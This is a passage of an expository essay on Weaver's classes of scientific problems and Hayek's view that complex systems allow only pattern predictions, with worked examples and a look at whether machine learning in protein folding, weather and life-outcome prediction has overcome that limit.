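# Organized complexity and the limits of prediction to patterns

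## What are problems of simplicity, disorganized complexity and organized complexity?

Problems of organized complexity involve many factors that act on one another in particular ways, so they cannot be solved with a short equation or by averaging over the factors. The term comes from Weaver's *Science and Complexity* (1948), an essay in *American Scientist* that sorts scientific problems into problems of simplicity, disorganized complexity and organized complexity. Warren Weaver was a mathematician who ran the natural-science programs of the Rockefeller Foundation, a major American research funder. According to the foundation's *Warren Weaver comes to the Foundation*, he saw his task there as applying the tools of the physical sciences to living matter, and the essay explains why he expected that to be hard. The economist Friedrich Hayek later used Weaver's distinction in an argument about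 how much some sciences can predict. SFI Press (2024), the Santa Fe Institute's publisher, reprinted the essay in a collection of 88 founding papers of complexity science.

### From one billiard ball to millions

According to Weaver, physical science before 1900 dealt mostly with problems of two variables, or at most three or four. His examples in *A Quarter Century in the Natural Sciences*, a 1958 restatement, are how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume and how electric current depends on voltage. These problems are simple because the investigator can treat one quantity as depending only on the other and still get usefully accurate results. Such work led to the telephone, the airplane and the hydroelectric plant. It helped biology less, because biologists can seldom hold all but two of a living thing's quantities constant.

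Weaver's main illustration is a billiard table. Take one ball. Kauffman, in *If, and, If So, How?*, an introduction to the essay, lists the steps of the classical method, and they fit the case well: choose the variables (the ball's position and velocity), write down the law by which they change, set the boundaries, give the starting state, and solve for the path. Ignoring friction, the ball runs straight until it meets a rail, where the part of its velocity that points at the rail reverses. With two or three balls the calculation gets surprisingly harder. With ten or fifteen, as in pool, Weaver calls it unmanageable, and he is careful about the reason. The theory is as good as before; the labor of following so many variables in detail is what defeats the calculator. (A computer now does that labor quickly, so this particular boundary has moved since 1948.)

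The problem becomes easier again with millions of balls on a very large table. Nobody can trace one chosen ball, but physicists can use statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk behavior of matter from averages over its particles, to calculate how many balls per second hit a stretch of rail, how far a ball travels on average before another hits it, and how many times per second it is hit. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. Such a system has very many variables, each of them erratic or even wholly unknown, but it still has orderly average properties.

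The method works even when individual events are unpredictable. A life insurance company cannot predict when a given customer will die, but it stays solvent because it knows how often deaths occur. Weaver adds that the precision increases with the number of variables. For example, if each customer independently has a 1 percent chance of dying within the year, a company with 100 customers expects one death, and the standard deviation, the typical distance between the forecast and the outcome, is also about one. With a million customers, it expects 10,000 deaths, and the standard deviation is about 100, or 1 percent of the forecast.

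### Why averages fail when the balls line up

That calculation depended on the assumption of independence. Weaver makes the same point with the balls. If they start in a row parallel to one side rail and all move in exactly parallel paths at right angles to the row, they never collide with one another, and they hit only two of the four rails. The usual averages would wrongly predict collisions and equal wear on all four rails. Only the arrangement of the balls has changed, while the table, the balls themselves and the laws of impact are the same as before.

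Mathematicians have since made the condition exact. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2024) proved a result for a thin gas of hard spheres that obey Newton's laws in open space. They draw the starting position and velocity of every sphere at random from one distribution, independently, except that no two spheres may overlap. Then they let the number of spheres N grow while the diameter ε shrinks, keeping N·ε^(d−1) close to 1, where d is the number of dimensions. In that limit, the joint distribution of a small group of spheres stays close to a product, f(z₁)·f(z₂)·…, where each z is the position and velocity of one sphere, so learning the state of one sphere gives practically no information about another. The function f describes a typical sphere and follows an equation that Ludwig Boltzmann wrote down in 1872. The result holds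 for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution, whereas Oscar Lanford's 1975 theorem covered only a short time.

*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025), a note on the companion paper, describes the starting state as "nearly uncorrelated". Weaver called it "helter-skelter". A row of evenly spaced balls moving in step violates this condition as badly as possible, because the position and direction of one ball determine those of all the others. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, however, so it doesn't establish how much correlation there can be before the averages become unreliable.

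Even a very small correlation between customers' deaths can make an insurer's forecast much less reliable. If an epidemic creates a correlation of just 0.001 between any two customers, the standard deviation for a million customers rises from about 100 deaths to about 3,150. That is nearly a third of the forecast number of deaths, and signing up more customers hardly lowers that share. The company can still handle one shared danger by adding it to the model as an extra variable, but this stops working when customers are connected in many different ways.

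Weaver's row of balls is a problem of simplicity, not organized complexity, because every ball moves the same way and the equation for one describes the motion of a million. The example does show that a very large number of variables is not enough to make averages valid. In a problem of organized complexity, the arrangement must matter and must not reduce to one simple motion repeated.

### Organized complexity

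Weaver describes problems of organized complexity as involving "a sizable number of factors which are interrelated into an organic whole." In a long list of examples, he asks what makes an evening primrose open when it does, what a gene is, how an organism's original genetic constitution expresses itself in the adult, and what the price of wheat depends on. He also lists the stabilization of a currency and the behavior of a labor union. In the wheat example, the harvest, incomes and the prices of other grains all affect the price, which in turn affects what farmers sow the following year. These many variables are related in a way that is complicated but not random.

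The clearest example on the list comes from chemistry. One substance can be a poison while another, whose molecules have the same atoms arranged as a mirror image, is harmless. Any count or average over the atoms is the same for both, so the difference is entirely in the arrangement.

Later accounts often place problems of organized complexity between the other two classes by number of variables. Ross Wirth, who introduced a reprint of the essay in Weaver and Wirth's *Science and complexity*, writes of "a moderate number of variables", and *Next-Generation Simulation Illuminates Scientific Problems of Organised Complexity* (2024) also describes organized problems as involving fewer variables than disorganized ones. Weaver admits the temptation to talk of a "middle region" but warns that its importance does not depend primarily on a moderate number of variables, and that its problems will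 often involve a considerable number. In the 1958 version he writes that the interrelation of all the variables, which the later accounts leave out, is "much more important than the mere number of variables". He gives no way of measuring organization, however, and *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) still found no agreed quantitative definition.

### The fifty-year forecast

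Weaver wrote that science must "over the next 50 years, learn to deal with these problems," and he saw two reasons for hope, both from the war. One was the electronic computer, which would handle calculations previously out of reach and prompt new methods of analysis. The other was the "mixed team" of wartime operations research, which had worked on questions like whether an Atlantic convoy should be large or small, and whether it should run straight or zigzag, which exposes it for longer. The answer depended on the ships available, the habits of submarines, and how well a tired or seasick lookout keeps watch, so the better groups included physiologists and psychologists as well as mathematicians and engineers. Weaver reports that they got useful answers.

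By "must", Weaver was making a demand, not promising that science would solve problems of organized complexity within fifty years. He thought the next half century would surely bring a great advance in handling them, but he used the words "conquest" and "victory" only for the other two classes.

The fifty years ended in 1998. In an introduction written a few years later, Wirth expressed surprise that the understanding of complexity had not come further, along with an optimism much like Weaver's. *Disconnected, fragmented, or united?* (2015), a review of network science, finds that scholars have improved their understanding of organized systems, though the work did not grow from Weaver's essay or from any single literature. This progress is reasonably consistent with the guarded version of the forecast but falls well short of the bolder one.

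### Does the scheme sort systems, or questions about them?

Gravity complicates Weaver's scheme. He counts the motions of the stars among the problems that averages can handle, but every star pulls on every other, whereas colliding balls affect each other only on contact. Campa, Dauxois and Ruffo (2009), in *Statistical mechanics and dynamics of solvable models with long-range interactions*, call a force long-range when its potential falls off with distance r no faster than 1/r^d in d dimensions, and gravity meets that definition. In a system with long-range forces, the energies of the parts do not add up to the energy of the whole.

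They show this with a model magnet. It has N elements, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1) and interacting equally with all the others. Its energy is −(J/2N) times the square of the sum of the elements, where J is the strength of the interaction. If J = 1, N = 1,000, and half the elements point up and half down, then each half, treated as a separate system of 500, has an energy of −250, for a total of −500. But the elements of the whole magnet sum to zero, so its energy is zero. The difference of 500 is due to the relation between the halves, and it grows as the system grows.

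Averages work for this magnet, even though it looks like an organic whole and *Equilibrium and out of equilibrium phase transitions* (2008) reports that textbooks sometimes declare statistical mechanics inapplicable to long-range forces. Swapping any two elements of the magnet changes nothing, so the mean direction m alone fixes the energy at −JNm²/2. The averaging does need more care than usual. Campa and colleagues show that fixing a system's energy and fixing its temperature, which ordinarily lead to the same predictions, can lead to different ones here. Such systems may also remain for a very long time in states that depend on how they started. An averaged description that follows the density of particles at each position and velocity partly accounts for even those states. So connecting everything to everything isn't enough to put a problem in the third class. The connections must also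 differ from one another in ways that affect the answer.

A clock is an awkward case for the opposite reason. It has few parts, but they must be connected in a particular way, and swapping two gears ruins it. Yet anyone can predict from two variables where the hands will be in an hour. Other questions, such as why the clock stopped or what will happen if a certain tooth breaks, require knowledge of how the parts engage. Weaver noted that a watch spring can be taken out and usefully studied by itself, whereas a heart taken out of a live animal permits only a limited range of studies. By that standard, even the harder questions about a clock are fairly easy.

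Cases like this suggest that the classes apply to questions rather than systems, and Weaver's own examples support this. How the pressure of a gas depends on its volume is a simple problem, while the motion of the gas's atoms is a disorganized one. He lists the fundamental laws of heredity among the successes of statistics and the working of the gene among the organized problems. An insurance company's customers are organisms, which are about as organized as anything known, but their death rate is still a statistical question. Weaver does at times speak of "systems which are organic wholes". This is harmless as shorthand, because most of what people want to know about an organized system depends on its particular connections. It is misleading if someone infers that no question about the system has a simple or a statistical answer.

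### What a neural network is

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, have a great many connected parts, and researchers disagree about how far anyone can explain or predict what they do. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing how a network works.

The basic part is the unit, also called a neuron. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by its own weight, adds up the results and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

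For example, suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −1.5 and a bias of 1. For the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 0.5·2 − 1.5·1 + 1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −1 and the output is 0.

A layer is a set of units that work in parallel, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. If every unit in a layer of 1,000 connects to every unit in another layer of 1,000, those connections have a million weights. Large networks have billions of weights. Activations are the numbers the units output for a given input. In ordinary use, the network computes new activations for each input using the same weights.

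Training sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It usually begins from random values and adjusts them by gradient descent. The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The training program uses calculus to find, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed a little. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

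Suppose the correct output in the example, for inputs 2 and 1, is 1, and the loss is the squared error, (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The loss's rates of change are −2 for the first weight, −1 for the second and −1 for the bias. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.6 and −1.45, and the bias becomes 1.05. The unit now outputs 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.04. In a network with many layers, backpropagation calculates these rates from the last layer back to the first, and training repeats the step many times on different examples.

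A language model is a neural network trained on text in this way. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The loss is large when it gave the actual next token a low probability. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train a chat assistant further on examples of good answers and on ratings.

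Researchers who look inside such a network want to work with pieces larger than single weights. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as that a picture contains a wheel or that a sentence is in French. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features more strictly, as the units of a network's representations that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. They concede that the notion is "central yet elusive".

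The units in a neural network often don't match features one to one. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a unit that is active for both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations, spread over several units. For example, three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present at full strength, a readout along its own direction gives 1, and a readout along either of the others gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. When two are present together, each reads 0.5. This works well as long as the features rarely occur at the same time.

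A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that carries out one task. For example, if some units respond to edges at various angles, and a unit in the next layer combines two of them to respond to a corner, then the edge units, the corner unit and the weights between them form a small circuit for detecting corners. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by finding such features and circuits. Bereska and Gavves describe its ambition as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as the outline of a computer program.

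## Why did Hayek hold that complex systems allow only predictions of patterns?

Hayek thought that any particular event in a system of organized complexity depends on more facts than anyone can gather, and that averages cannot replace the missing facts. A theory of such a system can therefore predict what kind of structure will appear, but not its details. He made this argument in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an essay he wrote in 1961 and published in 1964, and returned to it in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974).

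Hayek's main concern was economics. He thought economists had copied the methods of physics without asking whether they fit, and he had already complained in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) that discussions of scientific method drew almost entirely on classical physics. But he meant the argument to apply widely. According to *Lesser degrees of explanation* (Scheall, 2015), his lists of sciences of complex phenomena include linguistics, geology, evolutionary biology and the study of star formation. Wible (2025), reviewing a book that extends Hayek's theory to science and government, judges that Hayek apparently had less success with government.

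### Theories with blanks in them

Hayek's argument starts from what a theory is. In the textbook theory of the price of coffee, for example, buyers want a − b·p units at a price p, and sellers offer c + d·p. The price settles where the two amounts are equal, at p = (a − c)/(b + d). If a = 100, b = 2, c = 10 and d = 1, the price is 30.

Even without the numbers, the equation implies that if b and d are positive, the price of coffee rises when a rises, that is, when buyers want more coffee at every price. So the equation defines a class of possible outcomes, and the numbers determine which one occurs. A pattern prediction is a prediction that some outcome in the class will occur, without specifying which one.

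Hayek gives the example of telling a visitor that there is a rug in his study with a pattern of diamonds and meanders. He leaves out the size, color and arrangement of the shapes, but the visitor can still check the claim, and a bare floor or a striped rug would prove it wrong.

Hayek called the matching kind of explanation an explanation of the principle in *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on psychology. Most people roughly know how a clockwork makes a pair of hands turn at a steady speed. They can't tell from this, before they have built a particular clock, how fast it will run or where its hands will be at a given moment. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) describes a more ambitious case. Hayek borrowed the idea of negative feedback, in which a system corrects its own departures from a target as a thermostat does, to explain how purposive behavior can arise. We can't tell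 from this explanation what any particular person wants.

Hayek admitted that every explanation leaves something out, so explaining the principle differs from explaining the detail only in degree. Anyone who wants a more detailed explanation of a clock can measure its gears and spring. Hayek's argument is about systems where we can't get more detail by measuring the parts.

In a postscript that Scheall quotes, Hayek also concluded that in a complex system only the whole set of equations is generally valid. An apparent law relating one cause to its effect holds only while the other numbers stay the same. In the coffee example, one extra unit of demand raises the price by 1/(b + d), which is 1/3. If b rises from 2 to 4, the same extra unit raises the price by only 1/5.

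### How many facts a prediction needs

Hayek measured the complexity of a kind of phenomenon by the smallest number of distinct variables a model needs to reproduce its characteristic pattern, not by the number of its parts. A bottle of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, yet a formula with three variables reproduces how its pressure changes with volume and temperature. Competition, however, produces its typical results only among a fairly large number of people, so a model with two traders would not show them. The measure fills a gap that Weaver left, though the result depends on which features of a pattern someone regards as characteristic.

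Predicting a particular event in a system with many variables requires a lot of data. Hayek's standard example is the system of equations that the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras wrote for all the prices in an economy. With complete data, the equations would give the price and quantity of every good. But if the demand for each of 1,000 goods depends on all 1,000 prices, the demand side alone contains a million coefficients, even if every relation is linear. Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of the theory, called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could ascertain all the data, and Hayek quoted him with approval.

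The relevant facts are scattered as well as numerous. Each buyer and seller acts on particular knowledge, such as a farmer's knowledge that her well is running low, and no single observer has all of it. Hayek thought the market's great advantage was that prices reflect knowledge no planner could assemble. An economist cannot assemble it either, and so cannot know which prices would balance supply and demand everywhere.

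In his Nobel lecture, Hayek makes the same point with the example of a ball game between a few people of about equal skill. To predict the result, a scientist would need to know each player's attention and perceptions, and the state of their heart, lungs and muscles, at every moment of the game. Nobody can collect those facts, however well they understand how each would affect the result. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one they are watching, and what kinds of action to expect and not to expect.

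Hayek wrote in his 1964 essay that the resulting theory is "destined to remain 'algebraic'". He argued that an equation with the values of its variables left blank, which simpler sciences use as a tool for calculating particular events, may be the final product in the sciences of complex phenomena.

### Why averages cannot fill the blanks

Hayek used Weaver's distinction between disorganized and organized complexity to explain why economists could not use statistics as successfully as insurers use death rates. On Hayek's account, statistics deals with large numbers by treating the things it counts as if they had no systematic connections. In a problem of organized complexity, those connections are what need explaining.

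To illustrate the point, Hayek imagined people finding large numbers of computers in nature and trying to predict what they would do. He thought they would never succeed without knowing the mathematics built into the machines, and that without this knowledge no amount of statistics on the correlation between inputs and outputs would help. He added that researchers were making the same hopeless attempt with organisms, which are far more complex.

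For example, suppose some of the machines add two positive whole numbers and others multiply them. In both kinds, larger inputs tend to go with larger outputs, and someone who pooled the records and calculated the correlation would learn little more than that. In an introduction to a reprint of the essay, Moldoveanu suggests that this may be Hayek's most penetrating insight. Knowing a computer's code gives the observer new hypotheses to test and a way to state them in terms of algorithms instead of the movement of electrons.

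But the example supports a narrower conclusion than Hayek drew from it. An observer who guesses that one machine adds can check the guess against the records. The inputs 2 and 2 give 4 whether the machine adds or multiplies, but 3 and 5 give 8 if it adds and 15 if it multiplies. The observer can therefore use records of inputs and outputs to rule out wrong theories of a machine, even if a correlation coefficient is no help in finding the right one. Hayek's claim is plausible if "statistical information" means correlations averaged over many machines, but he gave no argument for it if the term covers every kind of inference from a full record of what each machine did.

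### What natural selection forbids

Hayek thought Darwin's theory of evolution was probably the best example of a valuable theory that describes only a pattern. Organisms reproduce with variations that their offspring inherit, and those with a better chance of survival leave more descendants. Over time, this should produce a great variety of structures adapted to their environment and to one another, but nobody can derive a particular species, such as the giraffe, from the theory.

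To do so, a biologist would need the facts of a very long history. Weimer (2020), in *Complex Phenomena and the Superior Power of Negative Rules of Order*, says that this history consists almost entirely of "frozen accidents", events that happened by chance and then constrained everything after them. For instance, once creatures with separate cells and then organs had appeared, evolution continued from those structures. Many such accidents presumably left no trace, so the data about them cannot be recovered.

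But the theory of evolution does rule out some outcomes. Hayek said he would regard it as refuted if horses suddenly began to give birth to foals with wings, or if cutting off a hind paw in successive generations of dogs led to puppies born without it. August Weismann had in effect tried the second test in the 1880s, when he cut off the tails of several generations of mice. Their young were still born with tails.

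Hayek thought that people underrate how much the theory rules out because they seldom imagine all the conceivable organisms that, according to the theory, will not appear in the foreseeable future. This is fair, although most of those organisms would equally surprise someone who had never heard of Darwin. The mice are a better example, because many nineteenth-century naturalists believed that animals could pass on changes acquired during their lives.

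### Can a brain explain a brain?

The obstacle described so far is a practical one. *The Sensory Order* illustrates it with ocean waves. Physicists may fully understand how waves form and travel, yet never be able to predict the shape of the wave that will form at a certain place and moment. Hayek expected science to keep pushing these limits back, but he also claimed that there is an absolute limit on explaining the human brain.

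Hayek held that explaining something means building a model of it in the brain, which requires classifying many elements at once by how they would behave in various combinations. He measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and the complexity of a classifying apparatus by the number of classes it must tell apart. If objects are described by ten yes-or-no properties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and the apparatus must be able to respond differently to each. Similarly, a machine that sorts objects by length needs responses for many lengths, though each object has only one. Hayek inferred that the apparatus must always be more complex than the objects it classifies, and therefore that no brain can fully explain a brain as complex as itself.

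He added the analogy of a calculating machine that can show numbers only up to 999,999,999. That figure alone is the sum of 500 million different pairs of numbers, the next one down is the sum of nearly as many, and so on. So the number of different calculations the machine can perform is far too large for it to display.

Hayek's inference has a gap because he measures the object and the apparatus in different ways. The sorting machine also has a length, and it could sort an exact copy of itself. His count shows that an apparatus needs more possible responses than any one object has properties, but not that the apparatus cannot contain a full description of one particular object built like itself. Programmers, for example, have written short programs that print their own complete text.

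Hayek limited the conclusion by allowing that people who understood the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. He thought this no more contradictory than a calculating machine that solves problems its makers have not solved. Before the machine gave its answer, its makers would know only that the answer had to satisfy certain conditions. So even if the argument succeeds, it limits what a person can grasp unaided but leaves open what a person with a machine can predict.

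The brain argument and the market argument do not depend on each other. Lewis (2017) points out that Hayek's main case against reducing the mind to physical events was always computational: it concerned the capacity of the brain doing the explaining. His social theory after 1960 relied on emergence, the idea that relations among the parts give the whole properties that the parts lack. Popper attacked Hayek's theory of mind, arguing that no causal or physiological theory can account for the use of language to describe and to argue. According to Man Without Qualities' *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2013), Hayek began a paper that seems to have been partly a reply, but he never finished it or answered Popper in print.

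### Do such theories forbid too little?

Popper's better-known challenge is that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, and that scientists should prefer theories that are easier to refute. Moldoveanu gives the example of a planet's orbit. Three points fix a circle, so a fourth observation can refute the theory that the orbit is circular. It takes five points to fix an ellipse, so refuting an elliptical orbit requires a sixth. (Moldoveanu gives the numbers as three and four, but the circular theory is still the easier one to refute.) A pattern theory does badly by this standard because it is compatible with a great many outcomes.

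Hayek called pattern predictions a "second best" but insisted that observation can still falsify them. In a passage of *Degrees of Explanation* that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces, he compares two statements about tomorrow's moon. One gives the time at which it will be full, to the second, and the other is only that it will not be full. Hayek held that the two differ in degree, although most people would call only the first a prediction. He was right about the logic, because a full moon tomorrow would refute the negative statement. But a theory that made only negative predictions would still be a poor theory of the moon.

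His own economics is a harder test of the reply. In the Nobel lecture he blamed extensive unemployment on a mismatch between the distribution of demand and the distribution of labor and other resources, caused by distortions in relative prices and wages. He said it would count against this account if wages rose generally, with a constant money supply, and unemployment did not follow. Yet he also said that economists cannot measure how far actual wages are from the ones that would balance the market, and cannot test statistically whether that gap causes goods and services to go unsold. So some observations would contradict the theory, but because its central quantity cannot be measured, a defender could explain away almost any awkward case by pointing to some unmeasured change.

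Scheall replies that defenders of every theory can do this. Anyone who wants to keep the claim that all swans are white can blame a reported black swan on the observer's eyesight, and Popper denied that a conclusive disproof is possible. This reply clears Hayek of inconsistency, but a practical difference remains, since an astronomer has far fewer ways to explain away a failed eclipse prediction than an economist has to explain away a failed recession forecast.

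Moldoveanu's more constructive answer is to change the variables, and he uses chaos theory as his example. Edward Lorenz published the paper that launched chaos theory in 1963, two years after Hayek finished his essay. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the outcomes are unrelated. One simple rule that behaves this way repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r·x·(1 − x). With r = 4, a start at 0.300 leads after ten steps to about 0.04, and a start at 0.301 leads to about 0.62. Measuring x to two decimal places is therefore not enough to predict its value after ten steps.

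But other quantities in the same system have exact values. For almost every starting point with r = 4, x spends one third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. And when r passes 3, the sequence stops settling on a single number and begins to alternate between two. An experimenter could look for this change at r = 3 in a physical system that follows the rule, and a change at 2.5 would refute the theory. The theory therefore meets Popper's demand for sharp tests, although it predicts a pattern and not the next value of x.

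This largely answers the complaint that pattern predictions are untestable. Researchers can have both insight into complex systems and strict tests if they find variables that express the pattern as a number, which undermines the choice between the two that Moldoveanu reads Hayek as offering. Hayek's central claim still holds, because the new variables describe the regime a system is in and don't help anyone predict the next value of x. Suitable variables also may not exist for a given system, and if they do, researchers may not find them.

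### Is the lack of data only temporary?

If the obstacle to prediction is missing data, better instruments might remove it. Hayek's account of the obstacle changed over time. In 1952 he wrote that complex phenomena involve more variables than the human mind can ascertain or effectively manipulate. By 1974 he considered manipulating them easy, because a modern computer could insert the data into the formulas and derive the prediction. The whole difficulty, he now thought, was ascertaining the facts, a problem he called "sometimes indeed insoluble".

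Progress in computing had thus already removed one of his two obstacles. His best example of the other, the shortage of data, is the market, where much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads and some of it shows only in what they do. This is a reason to expect the shortage to last in markets, but it doesn't follow from complexity alone. Hayek's example of the ball game is weaker, because sensors can already record some of the bodily facts he lists. The limit on prediction would need some other basis in a system whose parts can all be inspected, such as a neural network whose weights its developers can read.

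### The data problem and the theory problem

Scheall offers one possible basis for Hayek's view by distinguishing two obstacles that Hayek tended to conflate. The data problem is that scientists cannot gather the values their model needs. The theory problem is that the model is incomplete, so it would not predict the particular event even if scientists had every value. Hayek said in his Nobel lecture that the difficulties are not mainly about forming theories. But Scheall points to an earlier essay in which Hayek argued that hardly any social event falls within one discipline, which implies that any one discipline's theory is incomplete.

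The coffee market shows the difference. Suppose that buyers actually want 70 + t − 2p units, where t is the price of tea, but the economist's theory doesn't mention tea. While tea costs 30, the economist measures a = 100 and correctly predicts that coffee will cost 30. Then tea rises to 60, and coffee goes up to 40. The economist fails to predict this rise because the theory has no variable for the price of tea, even though that price is in every newspaper.

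Scheall places predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement with no empirical content, to 1, for a prediction that allows only one event. A complete theory with no data gives what he calls a mere pattern prediction, which falls somewhere between the two. Adding data raises the degree of a prediction, while removing variables from the theory lowers it, because the theory then describes only part of the pattern. If too few variables remain, the theory predicts nothing.

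There is no general way to decide whether a more complete theory with few data rules out more outcomes than a less complete one with many. That depends on how theory and data interact in each case, and some variables matter much more than others. A complete theory must also specify how the variables are connected and how far those connections can change before the pattern breaks down. Scheall concedes that all sciences face incomplete theories and missing data to some extent, so neither problem sharply separates the complex sciences from the rest. The two problems need different remedies, because better measurement helps with missing data but cannot by itself fix a theory that omits a relevant variable, such as the price of tea.

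## Have learning machines refuted the claim by predicting complex systems in detail?

Hayek claimed that statistics on inputs and outputs cannot replace knowledge of how a system works. Machine learning is a fairly direct test of this claim, because nobody has to write down the rule that connects the inputs to the outputs. It has predicted the shapes of proteins extremely well, the weather a few days ahead well, and the lives of individual children badly.

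### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds, that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape is a problem of organized complexity because the shape depends on the order of the amino acids, and amino acids far apart along the chain may end up touching. In principle, biologists could calculate the shape from the forces between the atoms. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call this approach theoretically very appealing but report that it has proved very hard even for moderate-sized proteins, partly because the simulations need too much computation.

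Their own system, AlphaFold 2, is a neural network from the AI company DeepMind. Its main input is a protein's sequence of amino acids. The software also looks up the sequences of related proteins, lines them up position by position, and adds the known structures of a few relatives if there are any. It then predicts the 3D position of every atom except the hydrogens and gives a confidence score for each amino acid.

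*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that the related sequences help because they reveal which amino acids evolve together. Suppose that position 12 in a family of proteins has a positive charge whenever position 80 has a negative one, and that when one charge flips during evolution, so does the other. The two positions are then probably neighbors in the folded shape. This is statistical evidence about particular connections, which Hayek thought statistics left out.

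Since 1994, a community experiment called CASP has run blind tests of methods for predicting protein structure. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the structures that experimenters find. Accuracy rose slowly until 2016, and the methods still could not reliably predict the structures of difficult proteins. Accuracy then rose sharply in 2018 and again in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 took part.

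One way to score a predicted protein structure is to lay the predicted chain over the measured one, drop the worst-fitting 5 percent of the amino acids, and calculate a typical distance (the root mean square) between the matching central carbon atoms. By this score, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in 2020, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold 2 was not just copying known structures, since its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 chains that became public after the training data ended and had no close relative in those data.

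A second score, lDDT, compares the distances between atoms within each structure, so it doesn't depend on how the two chains are laid over each other. AlphaFold's confidence score is a forecast of its own lDDT, and the two had a correlation of 0.76 across 10,795 chains. Users therefore have a reasonable idea of which predictions to trust.

Jumper and colleagues also report that accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences to line up, and that the system does much worse on proteins whose shape comes mostly from contact with other, different chains. (AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, addresses the second problem more directly by predicting several molecules together.) In both cases the input lacks information that the shape depends on. The system also predicts only a single structure, the one most likely to appear in the public archive of measured structures,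 and does not describe how the chain folds.

Even so, AlphaFold predicts an organized system precisely and on a large scale. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report that after decades of experiments, measured structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. They then applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

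### The weather, day by day

Traditional weather forecasts come from approximately solving the equations of atmospheric physics on a grid. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a neural network trained on 40 years of past weather. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and 12 hours ago, and produces a possible state 12 hours from now. Feeding the output back in for 30 steps gives a 15-day forecast. Each step starts from random noise, so every run gives a different possible future, and a set of runs is called an ensemble.

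Forecasters use ensembles because a single best guess becomes less useful as uncertainty grows. A network trained to minimize squared error produces something close to the average of the possible outcomes, which may not resemble any of them. Suppose the wind in ten days is equally likely to blow at 10 meters per second from the west or from the east. The average is zero, so a single forecast would show a calm day, even though that is not one of the possibilities. In an ensemble, half the runs would have a west wind and half an east wind.

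Scoring an ensemble requires a measure that rewards the right amount of spread. The standard measure takes the average distance between the runs and the actual outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. A lower score is better. If two runs give temperatures of 18 and 22 degrees and the actual temperature is 22, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A single forecast of 20 would score 2.

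On this measure, GenCast did better than ENS, the leading physics-based ensemble, on 97.4 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time in 2019. Its largest gains were often in the first three to five days, when it beat ENS by 10 to 30 percent on several variables. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) report in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that DeepMind's next system, FGN, beat GenCast on 99.9 percent of targets in 2023, by 6.5 percent on average. FGN also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones three to five and a half days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did with one day less lead time.

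Some of these gains shrink as the forecast gets longer. FGN's advantage on wind speed fell from about 10 percent at short range to 1 or 2 percent at long range. Longer forecasts are also less specific. A week before Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan in October 2019, GenCast's runs predicted a wide range of paths, and a day before, they nearly agreed. Alet and colleagues write that even the best models cannot make precise forecasts with perfect accuracy, because observations of the atmosphere are incomplete and what they miss can have a large effect later.

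A weather forecast therefore changes gradually from a nearly precise prediction into a pattern prediction. But a good ensemble provides more than the patterns Hayek described, because it attaches a probability to each range of outcomes. Forecasters can check those probabilities by comparing the spread of the runs with the size of the errors, and for FGN the two match closely at all forecast times.

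### The lives of children

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known attempt to predict individual lives from rich data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children and tested the children at home, collecting 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine. The organizers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family was evicted and whether a caregiver was laid off. They gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing.

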